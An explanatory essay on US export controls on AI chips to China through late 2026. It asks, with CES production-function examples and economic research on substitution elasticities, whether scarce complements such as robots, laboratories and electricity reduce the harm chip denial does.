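# Export Controls Beyond AI Chips: What Follows if Other Inputs Are the Bottleneck

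## Chip export controls, the AI workforce argument and the objection from other scarce inputs

Export controls are government rules that ban sales of an item to foreign buyers or require a licence for them. Since October 2022 the United States has used them to limit China's supply of the specialised chips that train and run AI models. One of the main arguments for doing so treats chips as a workforce. Chips run copies of a model and the copies do cognitive work, so the country with more chips has more workers. If the United States has ten times China's compute (the processing capacity that AI chips supply), does it get ten times the useful AI work?

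The AI workforce argument holds only if no other input limits the work. A model can propose a hundred drug compounds in an afternoon, but a laboratory still has to make and test them, and running ten times as many copies of the model does not provide ten times as many laboratories. Robots and the electricity that the chips consume can limit the work in much the same way. If inputs like these limit a country, extra chips add less than the number of AI workers suggests, and withholding chips from a rival may set it back less than supporters of the policy expect.

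### The controls, October 2022 to December 2026

On 7 October 2022, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the US Commerce Department that writes export rules, issued the rule that established the chip export controls. According to a law firm's alert from the following week, Wilson Sonsini's *BIS Implements New Semiconductor- and Supercomputer-related Export Controls and End-Use Controls* (2022), the rule covered advanced computing chips and computers containing them, and added controls on goods for Chinese chipmaking and supercomputers. It also claimed US jurisdiction over some products made abroad with American technology.

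The rule restricted chips by their specifications, so Nvidia, the American company that dominates the market, altered its designs slightly to stay under the limits. Lennart Heim, a researcher on compute policy, listed this among a series of failures in RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025). *Securing the AGI Laurel*, a paper from the Washington think tank CSIS, projected that China would have about 4.6 million AI chips at the end of 2025. More than half of them, roughly 2.7 million, would be versions that American firms had modified to sell legally in China.

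Another large share came from the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC, which breached the controls by making about 3 million chip dies for Huawei through a Chinese proxy company. Heim estimated that their combined computing power equaled that of around a million H100s, Nvidia's leading chip of 2023. Estimates of the number of smuggled chips at the time were in the tens of thousands.

BIS tightened controls on chipmaking equipment again on 2 December 2024 and added 140 organisations to the Entity List, its register of foreign parties subject to special licensing, according to the law firm Squire Patton Boggs. Chinese companies had already stockpiled several years' worth of high-bandwidth memory, a component of AI chips, because word of the restrictions leaked in July. In January 2025 the outgoing Biden administration published the AI Diffusion Rule, which would have set up a worldwide licensing system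 for advanced chips. The Trump administration announced on 13 May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule, according to an update to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits* (2025).

The United States then eased its controls. On 8 December 2025, President Trump said that Nvidia could sell its H200, a chip one generation behind the company's Blackwell line, to approved Chinese customers in return for a 25% cut of the revenue. The implementing rule followed on 15 January 2026. ArentFox Schiff's *BIS Relaxes Export License Review for H200 Chips to China and Macau* explains that BIS would now judge applications case by case instead of presuming that it would refuse them. The exporter had to certify that American orders would not be delayed, and show that the processing power it sent abroad would not exceed half of what it had shipped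 to customers in the United States.

Li's *US licenses widen Nvidia H200 access in China, but shipments remain minimal* (2026) reported that deliveries were still negligible in July. Nvidia then sold $2.4 billion of licensed chips to China in the quarter ending 25 October, before it stopped shipping them. AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026) quotes Colette Kress, the interim chief executive, confirming the halt without giving a reason.

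Until recently, a Chinese company that could not buy a restricted chip could rent one over the internet from a data centre in, say, Malaysia. The newest rule, in force since 19 November 2026, requires a licence for advanced chips going to any data centre worldwide that supplies "significant" compute to companies headquartered in China. BIS (2026) said the rule was meant to bring remote access into line with the existing limits on physical shipments. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) gives the threshold for "significant" as 12 million units of total processing performance, a measure that combines a chip's speed with the precision of its arithmetic. About 570 chips at the performance ceiling of the January rule would reach it, a small number for a modern data centre. Operators that already serve Chinese customers above the threshold have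 90 days to obtain a licence. The rule also adds licence requirements for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, with an exclusion for qualifying American-headquartered users, and formally removes most of the Diffusion Rule.

Congress may go further within weeks. *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) describes three bills that are on course to join the annual defence bill, though none is law as of 5 December. The AI Overwatch Act would bar sales of Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months. The Chip Security Act would require location tracking or inventory monitoring for exported chips. The MATCH Act targets chipmaking machines, including those of the Dutch firm ASML, and would give allied governments 150 days to align their controls. When the measures moved into the defence bill in July, Beijing called them a threat to global supply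 chains (Chow, 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*). Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, backed them for the first time on 3 December (Political Wire, 2026, *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill*). At a hearing the same day, Nvidia co-founder Jensen Huang told Scott that smugglers were getting computers with Nvidia chips into China (Mollman, 2026, *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security*).

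### Heim's AI employees

Heim wrote the RAND commentary in April 2025, a few months after the Chinese company DeepSeek had alarmed Washington with a model close to the American frontier. He expected China to match American models that year but argued that this mattered less than people thought. He compared chips to factory equipment: a firm with few production lines can still make one excellent product, but it cannot make many, make them cheaply, or try new ones on the side. Training a leading model takes only a fraction of a big country's compute, so China can concentrate what it has and produce a competitive one. The gap appears afterwards, when each country tries to use its models across its economy.

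Heim asked readers to picture AI systems as remote colleagues they have never met in person. The number of these "AI employees" a country can deploy depends on its compute, so a country with ten times the compute can deploy ten times as many. Those workers raise productivity and speed up innovation, which in turn increases national power.

The number of AI workers equals the compute set aside for running models divided by the compute each worker uses. A tenfold lead in compute becomes a tenfold lead in workers if both countries set aside the same share of their compute and their models are equally efficient. If Chinese models did the same job with half the compute, the lead would be fivefold.

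The figure of ten is also too rough to rely on, though it works as a round number for the argument. The commentary's chart gives the United States 77% of total compute capacity and China 12%, a ratio of about six to one. CSIS projected that the United States would have 14.3 million AI chips and China 4.6 million at the end of 2025, a ratio of about three to one, though American chips are more powerful on average. Later estimates vary with policy. Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial*, published on 2 December 2026, puts the 2027 gap between about sixfold and twelvefold.

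CSIS raises a more basic objection, disputing whether national totals are the right thing to count. Its paper argues that China needs only enough chips in one place for one laboratory to match the American leaders, and that it could probably manage this for now. Heim would accept much of that as a forecast, but the two disagree about how AI would give a country an advantage. Concentration matters most if the first country to build a vastly more capable system wins outright, while the national total matters most if AI changes national power by doing a great deal of ordinary work.

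The objection from other inputs applies to the second of these views. Someone making it can accept Heim's entire headcount but deny that ten times the workers do ten times the work, and Heim says little about this in the commentary. The sectors listed for AI employees are "drug discovery, logistics optimization, industrial robotics, and AI research itself". The first three all ultimately depend on physical equipment, such as test tubes, lorries and robot arms. Heim does mention the capacity to "deploy and integrate" AI, and integration presumably involves such equipment, but the arithmetic counts only chips.

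### The objection

Call the cognitive work that copies of AI models do AI labour. The objection then runs as follows.

1. AI labour produces most of its value together with other inputs, such as laboratories, robots and electricity.
2. Those inputs do not multiply when a country buys more chips, so each AI worker has fewer of them to work with.
3. Past some point the scarcest input sets the limit on output, and further AI labour waits for it.
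4. A country at that point gains little from extra chips.
5. A rival at that point loses little when someone denies it chips.

A pizza kitchen illustrates how one input can limit output. Each cook can prepare 20 pizzas an hour, and the kitchen's only oven can bake 40. Cooks and ovens are complements, meaning that each makes the other more valuable, since a cook without an oven sells no pizza. The kitchen makes 20 pizzas an hour with one cook and 40 with two, but still only 40 with ten. The oven has become the bottleneck, an input so scarce that adding more of the others raises output little. An economist would say that the oven's capacity is binding, meaning that it currently limits output and that easing it would raise output. With one cook, the shortage of cooks was binding, and the oven stood idle half the time.

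When the ten-cook kitchen competes with the one-cook kitchen, it has ten times the staff but sells only twice as much pizza. This illustrates the objection from other scarce inputs, which is right about the ten-cook kitchen.

Step 5 does not follow. The one-cook kitchen would double its output if it hired a second cook, so it loses 20 pizzas an hour under a rule that stops it hiring. The ten-cook kitchen could lose eight cooks and make just as many pizzas. We therefore can't infer how much a cook would add in the small kitchen from a shortage of ovens in the large one. To conclude that chip controls do little harm to China, the objector has to show that something other than chips is the bottleneck *in China*, at the level of compute that the controls leave it. Evidence that American data centres are waiting for power, or that American laboratories have a backlog, does not show this. If anything,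 a country with plenty of robots and electricity but few chips is like a kitchen with several ovens and one cook, which a hiring ban hurts most.

Electricity differs from the other scarce inputs because chips cannot run without it. A power shortage reduces the number of AI workers, while a shortage of robots or laboratories reduces how much each worker can do. A country's chip lead is the ratio of its usable AI compute to another country's, so it should exclude chips stored in warehouses for lack of a grid connection.

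Some work, such as software development, also needs hardly any physical inputs beyond the chips that run the AI. AI research needs chips for its experiments too, so it is likely to run short of compute itself. This matters for the politics of late 2026 because Rhodium Group puts recursive self-improvement, the use of AI to help build the next generation of AI models, at the center of the current argument over controls. According to Rhodium, Anthropic and many advocates of tight controls see a limited window in which to use the American compute lead, while Huang and others see self-improvement as one more step in ordinary development and think tighter controls would hasten China's self-reliance. A scarcity of robots does little to settle that dispute. The objection from other scarce inputs is strongest against the broader claim that more chips make an economy proportionally more productive.

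Real kitchens also adjust, and three questions about chip policy follow from how they do it.

- **How much less do chips matter?** Idle cooks can make salads, which need no oven. If AI labour can partly stand in for the scarce input, or move to work that does not need it, extra chips still add something. Economists express this with a production function, a formula that relates inputs to output.
- **What should a government target instead?** If ovens are the limit, a competitor might try to block their sale. That works only if it controls the supply and the buyer cannot soon find another, a position known as a chokepoint. An input can be a severe bottleneck and a hopeless target, because the rival makes its own.
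- **Does the effect last?** The owner can order a second oven. Once it arrives, the kitchen with ten cooks pulls ahead after all, and the shortage will have delayed its advantage without removing it.

### Three policies that people confuse

Discussions of "controlling" robots or power equipment often don't make clear who would lose access to what. An export control keeps an item from foreign buyers, while an import restriction keeps a foreign product out of the home market without depriving the foreign country of it. If the United States banned imports of Chinese robots, China would still have its robots, and American factories might have fewer. Fear of espionage or dependence may be a good reason for such a ban, but slowing Chinese automation is not an obvious one. Industrial policy, meaning government action to expand particular industries at home or among allies, aims to ease a country's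 own bottleneck and takes nothing from its rival. CSIS treats it as the other half of the chip strategy, in which export controls restrict China's supply while subsidies and partnerships increase America's.

Governments used several of these instruments on a single chip, the H200. The licence was an American export control. The 25% charge was a tariff on chips entering the United States from Taiwan before they went on to China. ArentFox Schiff suggests the chips were routed this way because US law forbids the government to charge fees for export licences. Tariffs normally protect a home market, but this one looks more like a charge on exports. The Chinese government also restricted imports. AsiaOne, drawing on Reuters reporting, describes around 600,000 H200s sitting in Hong Kong in November because Beijing had withheld approval for large-scale imports to the mainland.

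Those crates probably don't mean that China has enough chips. The same report says that Chinese companies face growing demand for computing power and that several of the largest had obtained about 10,000 H200s each. Beijing wants to depend less on American technology, and seems willing to leave its companies short of chips in the meantime.

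## How much a denied chip costs when other inputs are scarce

In the pizza kitchen, the oven set an absolute limit, so every cook after the second added nothing. Few real shortages are that strict. A factory with too few robots can use AI to schedule them better, and a laboratory with too few machines can use it to choose which experiments to run first. Economists model these in-between cases with the constant-elasticity-of-substitution (CES) production function, which has one parameter for how easily one input can replace another. Given that parameter and the amount of each input a country has, we can estimate how much output it loses when it is denied chips.

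### The formula

Y = [a·C^r + (1 − a)·K^r]^(1/r)

Y is output, C is AI labour and K is all the complements together, such as robots and laboratories. Electricity for data centres counts as part of C. The number a, between 0 and 1, sets the weight of each input.

The number r sets how easily the inputs replace each other. Economists usually convert it into the elasticity of substitution, sigma = 1/(1 − r), which is easier to interpret. If AI labour becomes 10% cheaper relative to robots, firms will use roughly 20% more of it per robot when sigma is 2, and about 5% more when sigma is 0.5.

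When sigma is zero, the inputs combine in fixed proportions and output depends on whichever is scarcer. When sigma is 1, the formula becomes the Cobb-Douglas function, Y = C^a·K^(1−a). Losing half of C then reduces output by the same percentage, however much K there is. As sigma grows without limit, the inputs become perfect substitutes, Y = a·C + (1 − a)·K, and a country can manage without one of them if it has enough of the other.

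The important threshold is an elasticity of substitution of 1. Below it, output approaches a ceiling as C grows with K fixed, and falls to zero if C disappears. Economists call such inputs complements in the strong sense.

The marginal product of AI labour, meaning the extra output from one more unit with K held fixed, is a·(Y/C)^(1/sigma). As a country adds chips, output grows more slowly than C, so Y/C shrinks and each new chip adds less. When sigma is low, the exponent 1/sigma is larger, so the value of extra chips falls faster.

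### The same cut in two countries

With a = 0.5 and sigma = 0.5, r is −1 and the formula simplifies to Y = 1/(0.5/C + 0.5/K). The numbers below are illustrative and the units are arbitrary. One unit of each input is the mix at which losing 1% of either reduces output by the same amount. We also assume that halving a country's chips halves its AI labour.

A chip-rich country has C = 10 and K = 1, while a chip-poor country has C = 1 and K = 10. Both produce 1.82. This is the strongest form of the objection to Heim's arithmetic, because the chip-rich country has ten times as many AI workers but produces no more.

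Halving the chips in each country reduces output to 1.67 in the chip-rich country, a loss of 8%, and to 0.95 in the chip-poor country, a loss of 48%. To do as much damage to the chip-rich country, a rival would have to halve that country's robots and laboratories instead. Before the cut, when the two economies have identical output, the marginal product of AI labour is about 0.017 in the chip-rich country and 1.65 in the chip-poor one, a hundredfold difference.

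The size of the cut also matters. If the chip-rich country loses nine tenths of its chips, going from C = 10 to C = 1 while K stays at 1, its output falls by 45%, because chips go from being plentiful to being as scarce as everything else. So finding that a mild export control did little harm doesn't show that a severe one would be harmless.

All of this depends on sigma, so here are the same cuts at other values, with a still at 0.5.

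| Sigma | Halve chips when C = 10, K = 1 | Halve chips when C = 1, K = 10 | Cut C from 10 to 1 when K = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (fixed proportions) | 0% | 50% | 0% |
| 0.3 | 1% | 50% | 26% |
| 0.5 | 8% | 48% | 45% |
| 1 (Cobb-Douglas) | 29% | 29% | 68% |
| Unlimited (perfect substitutes) | 45% | 5% | 82% |

As sigma falls, denying chips harms a chip-rich country less and a chip-poor country more. People who object that other inputs are scarce usually believe in strong bottlenecks, which means a low sigma. If they are right about that, and chips are China's bottleneck, then export controls hurt China more than the average economist would predict.

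So whether the objection holds depends on the ratio of AI labour to complements in the targeted country. If China has ample electricity and robots but few chips, its losses are those in the second column, no matter how long American data centres wait for power.

The example exaggerates the harm by treating AI as the only source of cognitive work, when people do it too. Suppose people in the chip-poor country supply one unit of cognitive labour, AI supplies another, and the two are interchangeable. Halving the chips then cuts the total from 2 to 1.5, and output falls by 22% instead of 48%. Human labour offsets less of the loss as AI takes over work that people used to do, or does work for which there were never enough people.

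### Jones and Tonetti's weak links

The most developed argument for a low sigma is in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, by the Stanford economists Jones and Tonetti (2026). They model all production as a long list of tasks that complement one another. Within a single task, machines and people are perfect substitutes, so a firm uses whichever is cheaper. Across tasks, sigma is below 1, so even if every task but one reached infinite output, the remaining task would limit how much the economy could produce.

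Jones and Tonetti set sigma at 0.3. They cite estimates of how easily machines replace workers in the economy as a whole, which range from 0.3 to 0.7. They treat these as upper limits because the estimates include the effect of firms handing whole tasks over to machines, which the task-level sigma leaves out.

Their other evidence comes from computers. A modern chip has about 50 million times as many transistors as one from the 1970s. If computing replaced other inputs easily, the share of national income going to computer owners should have grown as the machines improved. The share did rise in the late 1990s, from about 3.7% to 4.3% of income in the American private business sector, but it has since fallen to 3.0%. The price of computing fell faster than its use grew, as happens when sigma is below 1. This is fairly persuasive evidence about computers up to the early 2020s, but those computers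 needed instructions from people, and a chip running an AI agent may not be the same kind of input.

Jones and Tonetti then ask what would happen if AI made some set of tasks infinitely productive while everything else stayed the same. If those tasks account for a share s of total costs, output rises by a factor of (1/(1 − s))^(sigma/(1 − sigma)). Software is about 2% of US GDP, so infinite software would make the country about 2% richer with sigma at 0.5, and less than 1% richer with sigma at 0.3. The result is often simplified to say that infinite software adds only software's share of GDP, which is accurate only when the share is small and sigma is 0.5. The simplified version appears without those conditions in Jones's slides for a May talk at Stanford (Jones 2026, *A.I. and Our Economic Future*).

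Jones and Tonetti assume that cognitive tasks account for a third of GDP. Automating all of them with infinite productivity would raise GDP by only about 18% if sigma is 0.3. In Jones's essay in the *Journal of Economic Perspectives*, GDP rises by a similar 19% when AI replaces cognitive labour worth half of all inputs, according to the managing editor's post on Conversable Economist, *Growth Effects of AI Modest for a Decade or Two at Least* (2026). To get that figure from the formula, sigma has to be 0.2, which is a tighter bottleneck.

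This is the strongest support for the objection as it applies to chip controls. If unlimited AI would add only 18% to output in this exercise, a country that had it and then lost all of it would see output fall by about 15%, because people would resume the cognitive work they did before AI arrived. No chip embargo could reduce ordinary output by more than that in the short run, whichever input was scarce.

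The ceiling depends heavily on sigma, however. Infinite cognitive automation raises output by 50% when sigma is 0.5 and more than triples it when sigma is 0.75, so losing the AI would reduce output by a third in the first case and by 70% in the second. The ceiling also depends on the cost share. When sigma is below 1, an input earns a larger share of income as it becomes scarcer relative to other inputs. In a country with cheap and abundant robots, cognitive work would therefore account for more than a third of costs, and losing the AI would reduce output by more.

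Jones and Tonetti also simulate the next century. In their simulations, automation produces ideas that improve machines, and better machines lead to more automation. If AI continues the historical pattern, income per person in 2060 is only 13% higher than under constant growth. In a faster scenario, machines everywhere improve as quickly as they have in the computer industry. Growth then approaches 10% a year by 2040, and income becomes infinite before 2060 unless some essential tasks always need people.

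These numbers have changed between versions. Critics often quote gains of 4% by 2040 and 19% by 2060, from the January draft by Jones and Tonetti. The 13% figure comes from the March version. The May slides by Jones put the slow scenario at 15% and raise growth in the fast one to 13% a year by 2040. Jones and Tonetti asked ChatGPT which tasks firms had automated since 1950, and they acknowledge how much depends on its answers. When they halved its estimates, their lower bound on how much faster machines improve than people in the private business sector fell from 3.6 percentage points a year to 0.1.

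### The critics

Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, complains that nothing in the model is specific to AI. In the model, new ideas improve all tasks according to a fixed pattern, whereas in practice a severe bottleneck attracts money and inventors. The model also has no separate role for AI that improves AI. Coey suggests adding a stock of digital workers that grows with investment, which would directly relieve the shortage of slowly improving human labour. Coey doesn't build such a model, and concedes that extensions are much easier to suggest than to build.

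Coey's point about inventors also applies to a country under export controls, which has every reason to look for ways to work with fewer chips. Sigma is therefore probably higher over ten years than over one.

In Jones and Tonetti's simulations, growth is slow because people keep doing the last tasks that haven't been automated. In a July 2026 post, Bayesian Investor argues that these weak links won't last. He expects general-purpose robots to do physical work about as well as a typical person around the end of this decade. After that, sigma, the elasticity of substitution between human and automated tasks, would stop mattering. Growth would exceed 30% a year by 2040, and the remaining limits would be things like energy.

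That forecast is aggressive, but it bears on the objection even if the date is wrong. If robots take over the last human tasks, K consists of robots and power plants instead of people. The bottleneck is then something a country can manufacture, so which countries are short of it depends on their industrial capacity.

Robots also need computing, which blurs the line between C and K. Bara (2025), in *Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model*, cites estimates that running a language model on reasoning tasks takes 10^11 to 10^13 arithmetic operations a second, while handling objects dexterously in real time takes 10^15 to 10^18. In Bara's numerical example, growing compute automates cognitive work after about 11 years and physical work after about 92. These dates are unreliable because the example sets the world's AI compute at 10^22 operations a *year*, while the paper earlier gives the same number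 as a rate per second. But if physical work takes even roughly a thousand times more compute to automate than cognitive work, a country's shortage of robot labour may be partly a shortage of chips.

The biggest disagreement over sigma comes from *Consequences of Automating Remote Work*, which Matthew Barnett wrote for the research group Epoch AI. It uses the same CES function, but replaces C with remote work (anything a person can do from home on a computer) and K with all other work. Barnett had a language model sort the tasks in a US government database of occupations and found that 34% could be done remotely. Barnett's pessimistic value for sigma is 0.5, borrowed from studies of how people trade off food against other goods, and the optimistic value is 10. With a hundred to a thousand times as many remote workers, GDP doubles in the pessimistic case and grows more than tenfold in the optimistic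 one.

At a sigma of 0.5, Barnett gets a doubling of output where Jones and Tonetti get a 50% gain, though their cost shares are almost the same. Most of the gap comes from Barnett's extra assumption that half of the displaced remote workers move into other jobs. Those workers are 17% of the workforce and join the 66% who already do in-person work, which expands K by about a quarter. Combined with the 50% gain, this expansion nearly doubles output. AI labour can therefore relieve a shortage of complements indirectly, by freeing people to supply them. The simple formula leaves out this effect because it holds K fixed.

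The case for a sigma well above 1 is weaker. It relies partly on the pandemic, when roughly a third of American workers moved to remote work and GDP fell by only about 9%. Barnett acknowledges that this may be because much in-person work could always have been done from home. The case also draws on studies of how easily graduates replace less educated workers, with typical estimates between 1 and 3, but those graduates can also do physical work.

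A high sigma also may not last. *Comment on Barnett 2025*, a reply posted on the Effective Altruism Forum, splits the economy into two kinds of firm that use different mixes of remote and in-person work. In this model, as remote labour becomes abundant, the economy uses up the easy substitutions first, so the overall sigma can fall from a high value to below 1 and growth slows sharply.

Growth isn't necessarily slow when tasks are complements. Epoch AI's *AI and Explosive Growth Redux* describes simulations with complementary tasks in which growth can pass 20% a year with only 30% of tasks automated.

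None of these papers measures how well AI labour substitutes for robots or laboratory equipment. They measure how well machines substitute for workers, or graduates for non-graduates, and applying their results to AI is a large extrapolation. For factories and laboratories, a sigma somewhat below 1 seems the safest guess. With a sigma in that range, the table above shows that denying chips does little harm to a country with plenty of them and great harm to one with very few.

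### AI research

AI research is the only activity for which anyone has tried to estimate sigma using AI companies' own figures. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) uses data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024 to examine whether AI that improves AI could keep accelerating on a fixed stock of chips. If researchers and compute are complements, it probably couldn't, because even a million brilliant automated researchers would have to wait for compute to run their experiments.

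The estimates are based on changes in prices. Over the decade, compute became much cheaper relative to researchers' wages. If companies responded by using far more compute per employee, the two inputs are easy to substitute, whereas little change in the mix would mean they are complements. The first version of the analysis put sigma, the elasticity of substitution, at 2.58, which makes research labour and compute strong substitutes. The second put it at −0.10. A negative sigma is impossible in the theory, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, which would mean that companies use the two inputs in fixed proportions.

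The two versions define the compute input differently. The first counts raw compute. The second counts how many experiments a company can run at close to the size of its largest models, so it divides research compute by the compute used for training. Raw compute got cheaper relative to wages, but training runs grew faster than the price of compute fell, so a near-frontier experiment got more expensive relative to wages. In both versions, companies spent a growing share of their research budgets on compute. In the first, this means they were substituting towards compute as it got cheaper, whereas in the second they spent a larger share on it even as it got more expensive, evidently because they couldn't do without it.

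Which version is right depends on whether AI progress needs large experiments or whether small ones will do, and the available data can't settle that. Whitfill and Wu had no separate figures for research compute, so they took a news report that OpenAI spent a third as much on it as on training in 2024, and applied that ratio to every company in every year. In the second version, this makes the number of near-frontier experiments constant by assumption, and they warn that the estimate could be badly wrong because of it. The first version's estimate is also uncertain, since its sigma fell from 2.58 to 0.89, on the other side of the dividing line, when they calculated compute prices another way. Both estimates are based on only 27 observations.

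Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) tries to narrow the range by working out how much faster each value would let software improve in a laboratory with fixed compute and unlimited AI researchers of unlimited ability. With a = 0.5 and r = −0.4, a value Epoch AI had borrowed from American manufacturing, software could improve about six times faster than today. With r = −0.2, it could improve about 30 times faster. Forethought finds a maximum speedup of less than ten times implausible, because such researchers could design better experiments, run smaller ones and stop failing ones early. It settles on r between −0.2 and 0, or a sigma between about 0.83 and 1.

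Forethought's best argument is historical. Over the past decade, training runs grew so much faster than the world's supply of AI chips that the number of near-frontier experiments anyone could run fell, yet algorithms kept improving. That is hard to reconcile with a sigma of zero. The ceiling of ten is a judgement based partly on conversations with AI researchers, and Forethought describes the work as a rough research note.

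Much of this dispute does not matter for export controls, though. The debate about self-improving AI is about what happens when AI labour grows and compute does not, whereas an export control reduces both. The AI researchers in Whitfill and Wu's model also run on chips, so a company that loses half its chips has half as many AI researchers and half as much compute for experiments. In their formula, halving both inputs halves research effort at any value of sigma.

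Two things limit how much losing chips slows research. Researchers working in parallel duplicate some of each other's work, so halving the effort cuts progress by somewhat less than half. Human researchers also remain, and they help most if compute and labour are good substitutes, though they offset less of the loss as AI does more of the research. A shortage of robots or laboratory equipment hardly changes any of this.

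### Moving chips between uses

So far we have assumed that each country has a single use for its chips. In practice it has thousands, and it will not cut them all equally. A country that loses half its chips can drop the uses worth least to it, perhaps joke videos and casual chatbot conversations, and keep the rest. Chip denial should therefore cost it less than an estimate based on the average value of its chip uses.

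Software, however, gives chips a use even when other inputs are scarce. Chips that would be nearly useless in a factory with no robots can be used to write code instead. A country that can use chips this way never reaches the point where extra chips are worthless, so it always loses something when it is denied them.

Both effects show up when the chip-rich country has a second use for its chips. It still has C = 10 and K = 1, and its factories still follow the formula with sigma at 0.5. Suppose each unit of AI labour in software adds 0.125 to output, however many units are already there. The country gets the most from its chips by putting 3 units into factories and 7 into software, because a fourth unit in the factories would add only 0.1. Total output is 2.38.

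If the chip supply is halved and every user takes the same cut, output falls by 31%. If the country instead keeps all 3 units in the factories and takes the whole cut out of software, output still falls by 26%. That is more than three times the 8% loss when factories were the only use, even though the factories, where robots are scarce, lose no output. The figure of 0.125 is invented, and a less valuable alternative use would give a smaller loss, but any use that draws chips away from the factories pushes the loss above 8%.

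Software does need some complements. Jones notes in the essay's abstract that computers invert matrices very quickly, but people still decide which matrix to invert. Firms also need customers and time to reorganise. Shortages of these inputs differ from a shortage of robots, and evidence about robots is of little use in assessing them.

Who decides which uses to drop matters as much as how many there are. In a market, the price of computing rises and the buyers willing to pay least drop out first. A government that cares about military power would instead supply its intelligence agencies and its best AI laboratory first and let everyone else go short. CSIS's argument about concentrating chips in one laboratory assumes something like this. Under such a government, chip controls would mostly affect the broad commercial use that Heim had in mind when he counted AI employees, which is also where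 other scarce inputs are most likely to limit the damage.

Reallocating chips protects cyber operations better than it protects AI research. Finding security holes in other people's software takes computing and expertise but hardly any physical equipment, and software's 2% share of GDP is a poor measure of how much this work matters. Jones argues that weak links delay the benefits of AI but may speed up harms, such as hacking the financial system, because breaking one link is enough to break the chain. In a country with very few chips, they could well be the binding input for this work. But a state that gives hacking high priority can protect it from all but the deepest cuts in chip supply by taking chips from lower-priority companies.

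AI research is harder to shield because a leading laboratory can always use more compute to run more AI researchers, test more ideas and train a larger model, and its foreign competitors are doing the same. Even if a government gives its best laboratory first claim on every chip in the country, the country's total supply still limits what the laboratory can use.

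## What makes an input worth controlling

A bottleneck input is worth restricting only for a country that also controls its supply. Export controls cannot deprive a rival of an input that the rival can produce itself.

An input can be worth controlling even if it is plentiful now. A well-run kitchen has all the flour it needs, but someone who owned every mill could close it within weeks. Whether to control an input depends on how short of it the target would be after the cut, once the target has done everything it can to find a replacement.

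An input is worth controlling if it passes five tests:

1. **It would be binding for the target.** Output has to fall when the supply does, even after the target has run down its stocks and used its idle capacity.
2. **The coalition imposing the control holds nearly all the supply.** Otherwise buyers change supplier.
3. **Replacement is slow.** The target will start work on its own version on the day of the ban, if not before.
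4. **Governments can enforce the rule.** Smuggling, foreign subsidiaries and slightly modified products all wear a ban down.
5. **The controller can bear the cost.** This includes its own firms' lost sales and whatever the target does in return.

Economic theory is most useful for assessing need, supply and replacement. *A Framework for Geoeconomics* (Clayton, Maggiori and Schreger, 2026) describes strategic sectors as those whose products are widely used, add a lot of value for the buyer and have poor substitutes. The record of past embargoes is a better guide to enforcement and cost.

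### How much a cut-off costs the buyer

Clayton, Maggiori and Schreger (2025), in *Putting Economics Back Into Geoeconomics*, calculate what a country loses when a foreign power stops selling to it. They study coercion, where a powerful country threatens a cut-off to win a concession, and the loss is the most it can demand. The same calculation applies to chip controls, which inflict the loss instead of threatening it.

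In their model, a country makes its final output from many traded inputs, which it combines with a CES function like the one in the previous section. After a cut-off it spends its whole budget on the inputs that remain. The natural logarithm of its output then falls by

[β/(σ − 1)] · ln[1/(1 − Ω)]

Here Ω is the share of its input spending that used to go to the withheld goods, σ is the elasticity of substitution between inputs, and β, which is below 1, measures returns to scale. If β is 0.8, a value from the same economists' later work, using 10% more of every input raises output by about 8%.

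If a country spends 10% of its input budget on goods that are then withheld, it loses 1.7% of its output when sigma, the elasticity of substitution, is 6, 8% when sigma is 2, and 16% when sigma is 1.5. If it spends 30% of the budget on them, it loses 25% when sigma is 2. Withholding an input therefore hurts most when the buyer spends a lot on it and has little to replace it with.

The formula holds only for a sigma above 1. At 1 or below, losing any one input stops production altogether. The effect of a cut-off depends on how well one supplier's chip replaces another's, and the two can be fairly good substitutes even when nothing except a chip will do the job. The previous section settled on a sigma somewhat below 1 for factories and laboratories, but that sigma measured how well AI labour substitutes for robots and equipment.

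The model also assumes that the target country is too small to affect world prices. China buys enough to move prices and attract new suppliers, so the formula is better for identifying which factors matter than for estimating the effect of chip controls.

The effect of withholding an input depends on how much of the supply a coalition controls. In *A Theory of Economic Coercion and Fragmentation*, Clayton, Maggiori and Schreger (2026) model a country's imports of a single type of input. If a coalition withholds a share ω of those imports, the price of an equally useful bundle of imports rises by a factor of [1/(1 − ω)]^(1/(σ − 1)). Here σ measures substitution between foreign suppliers. The table uses the paper's two values of σ, 6 for goods and non-financial services and 1.78 for finance.

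| Share of imports withheld | Price multiple, sigma 6 | Price multiple, sigma 1.78 |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.15 | 2.4 |
| 85% | 1.46 | 11 |
| 95% | 1.82 | 47 |
| 99% | 2.51 | 367 |

Buyers would turn to domestic suppliers or go without rather than pay 47 times the old price, which limits the damage. But the steepness near the bottom of the table still matters for policy, because when substitutes are poor, a coalition whose share slips from 95% to 85% loses about three quarters of its effect on the price. *Understanding Geoeconomics in a Volatile World* (Clayton, Maggiori and Schreger, 2026) gives the example of finance, where a Chinese alternative that grew from 1% of the market to 10% would reduce US power more than any later gain of the same size.

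A country that expects to be cut off starts building alternatives early, so even a threat that nobody carries out can reduce the threatening country's leverage. Russia, for example, developed its own payment system and connected to Chinese ones after it annexed Crimea in 2014. Clayton and colleagues think this helps explain why the sweeping financial sanctions after 2022 had a somewhat muted effect.

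These estimates describe the medium run, after buyers have had time to rearrange their purchases. In the first months a cut-off would hurt more.

Liu and Yang (2024), in *International Power*, also account for the target's ability to retaliate. They compare one country's share of another's imports with the dependence in the opposite direction. The 2025 version divides import dependence by the trade elasticity (sigma minus 1 in their model), so the same import share counts twice as much in a sector with half the elasticity. Taiwan scores highly against many countries, despite its modest size, because of its semiconductors. Germany is vulnerable to China because it relies on Chinese minerals that are hard to replace.

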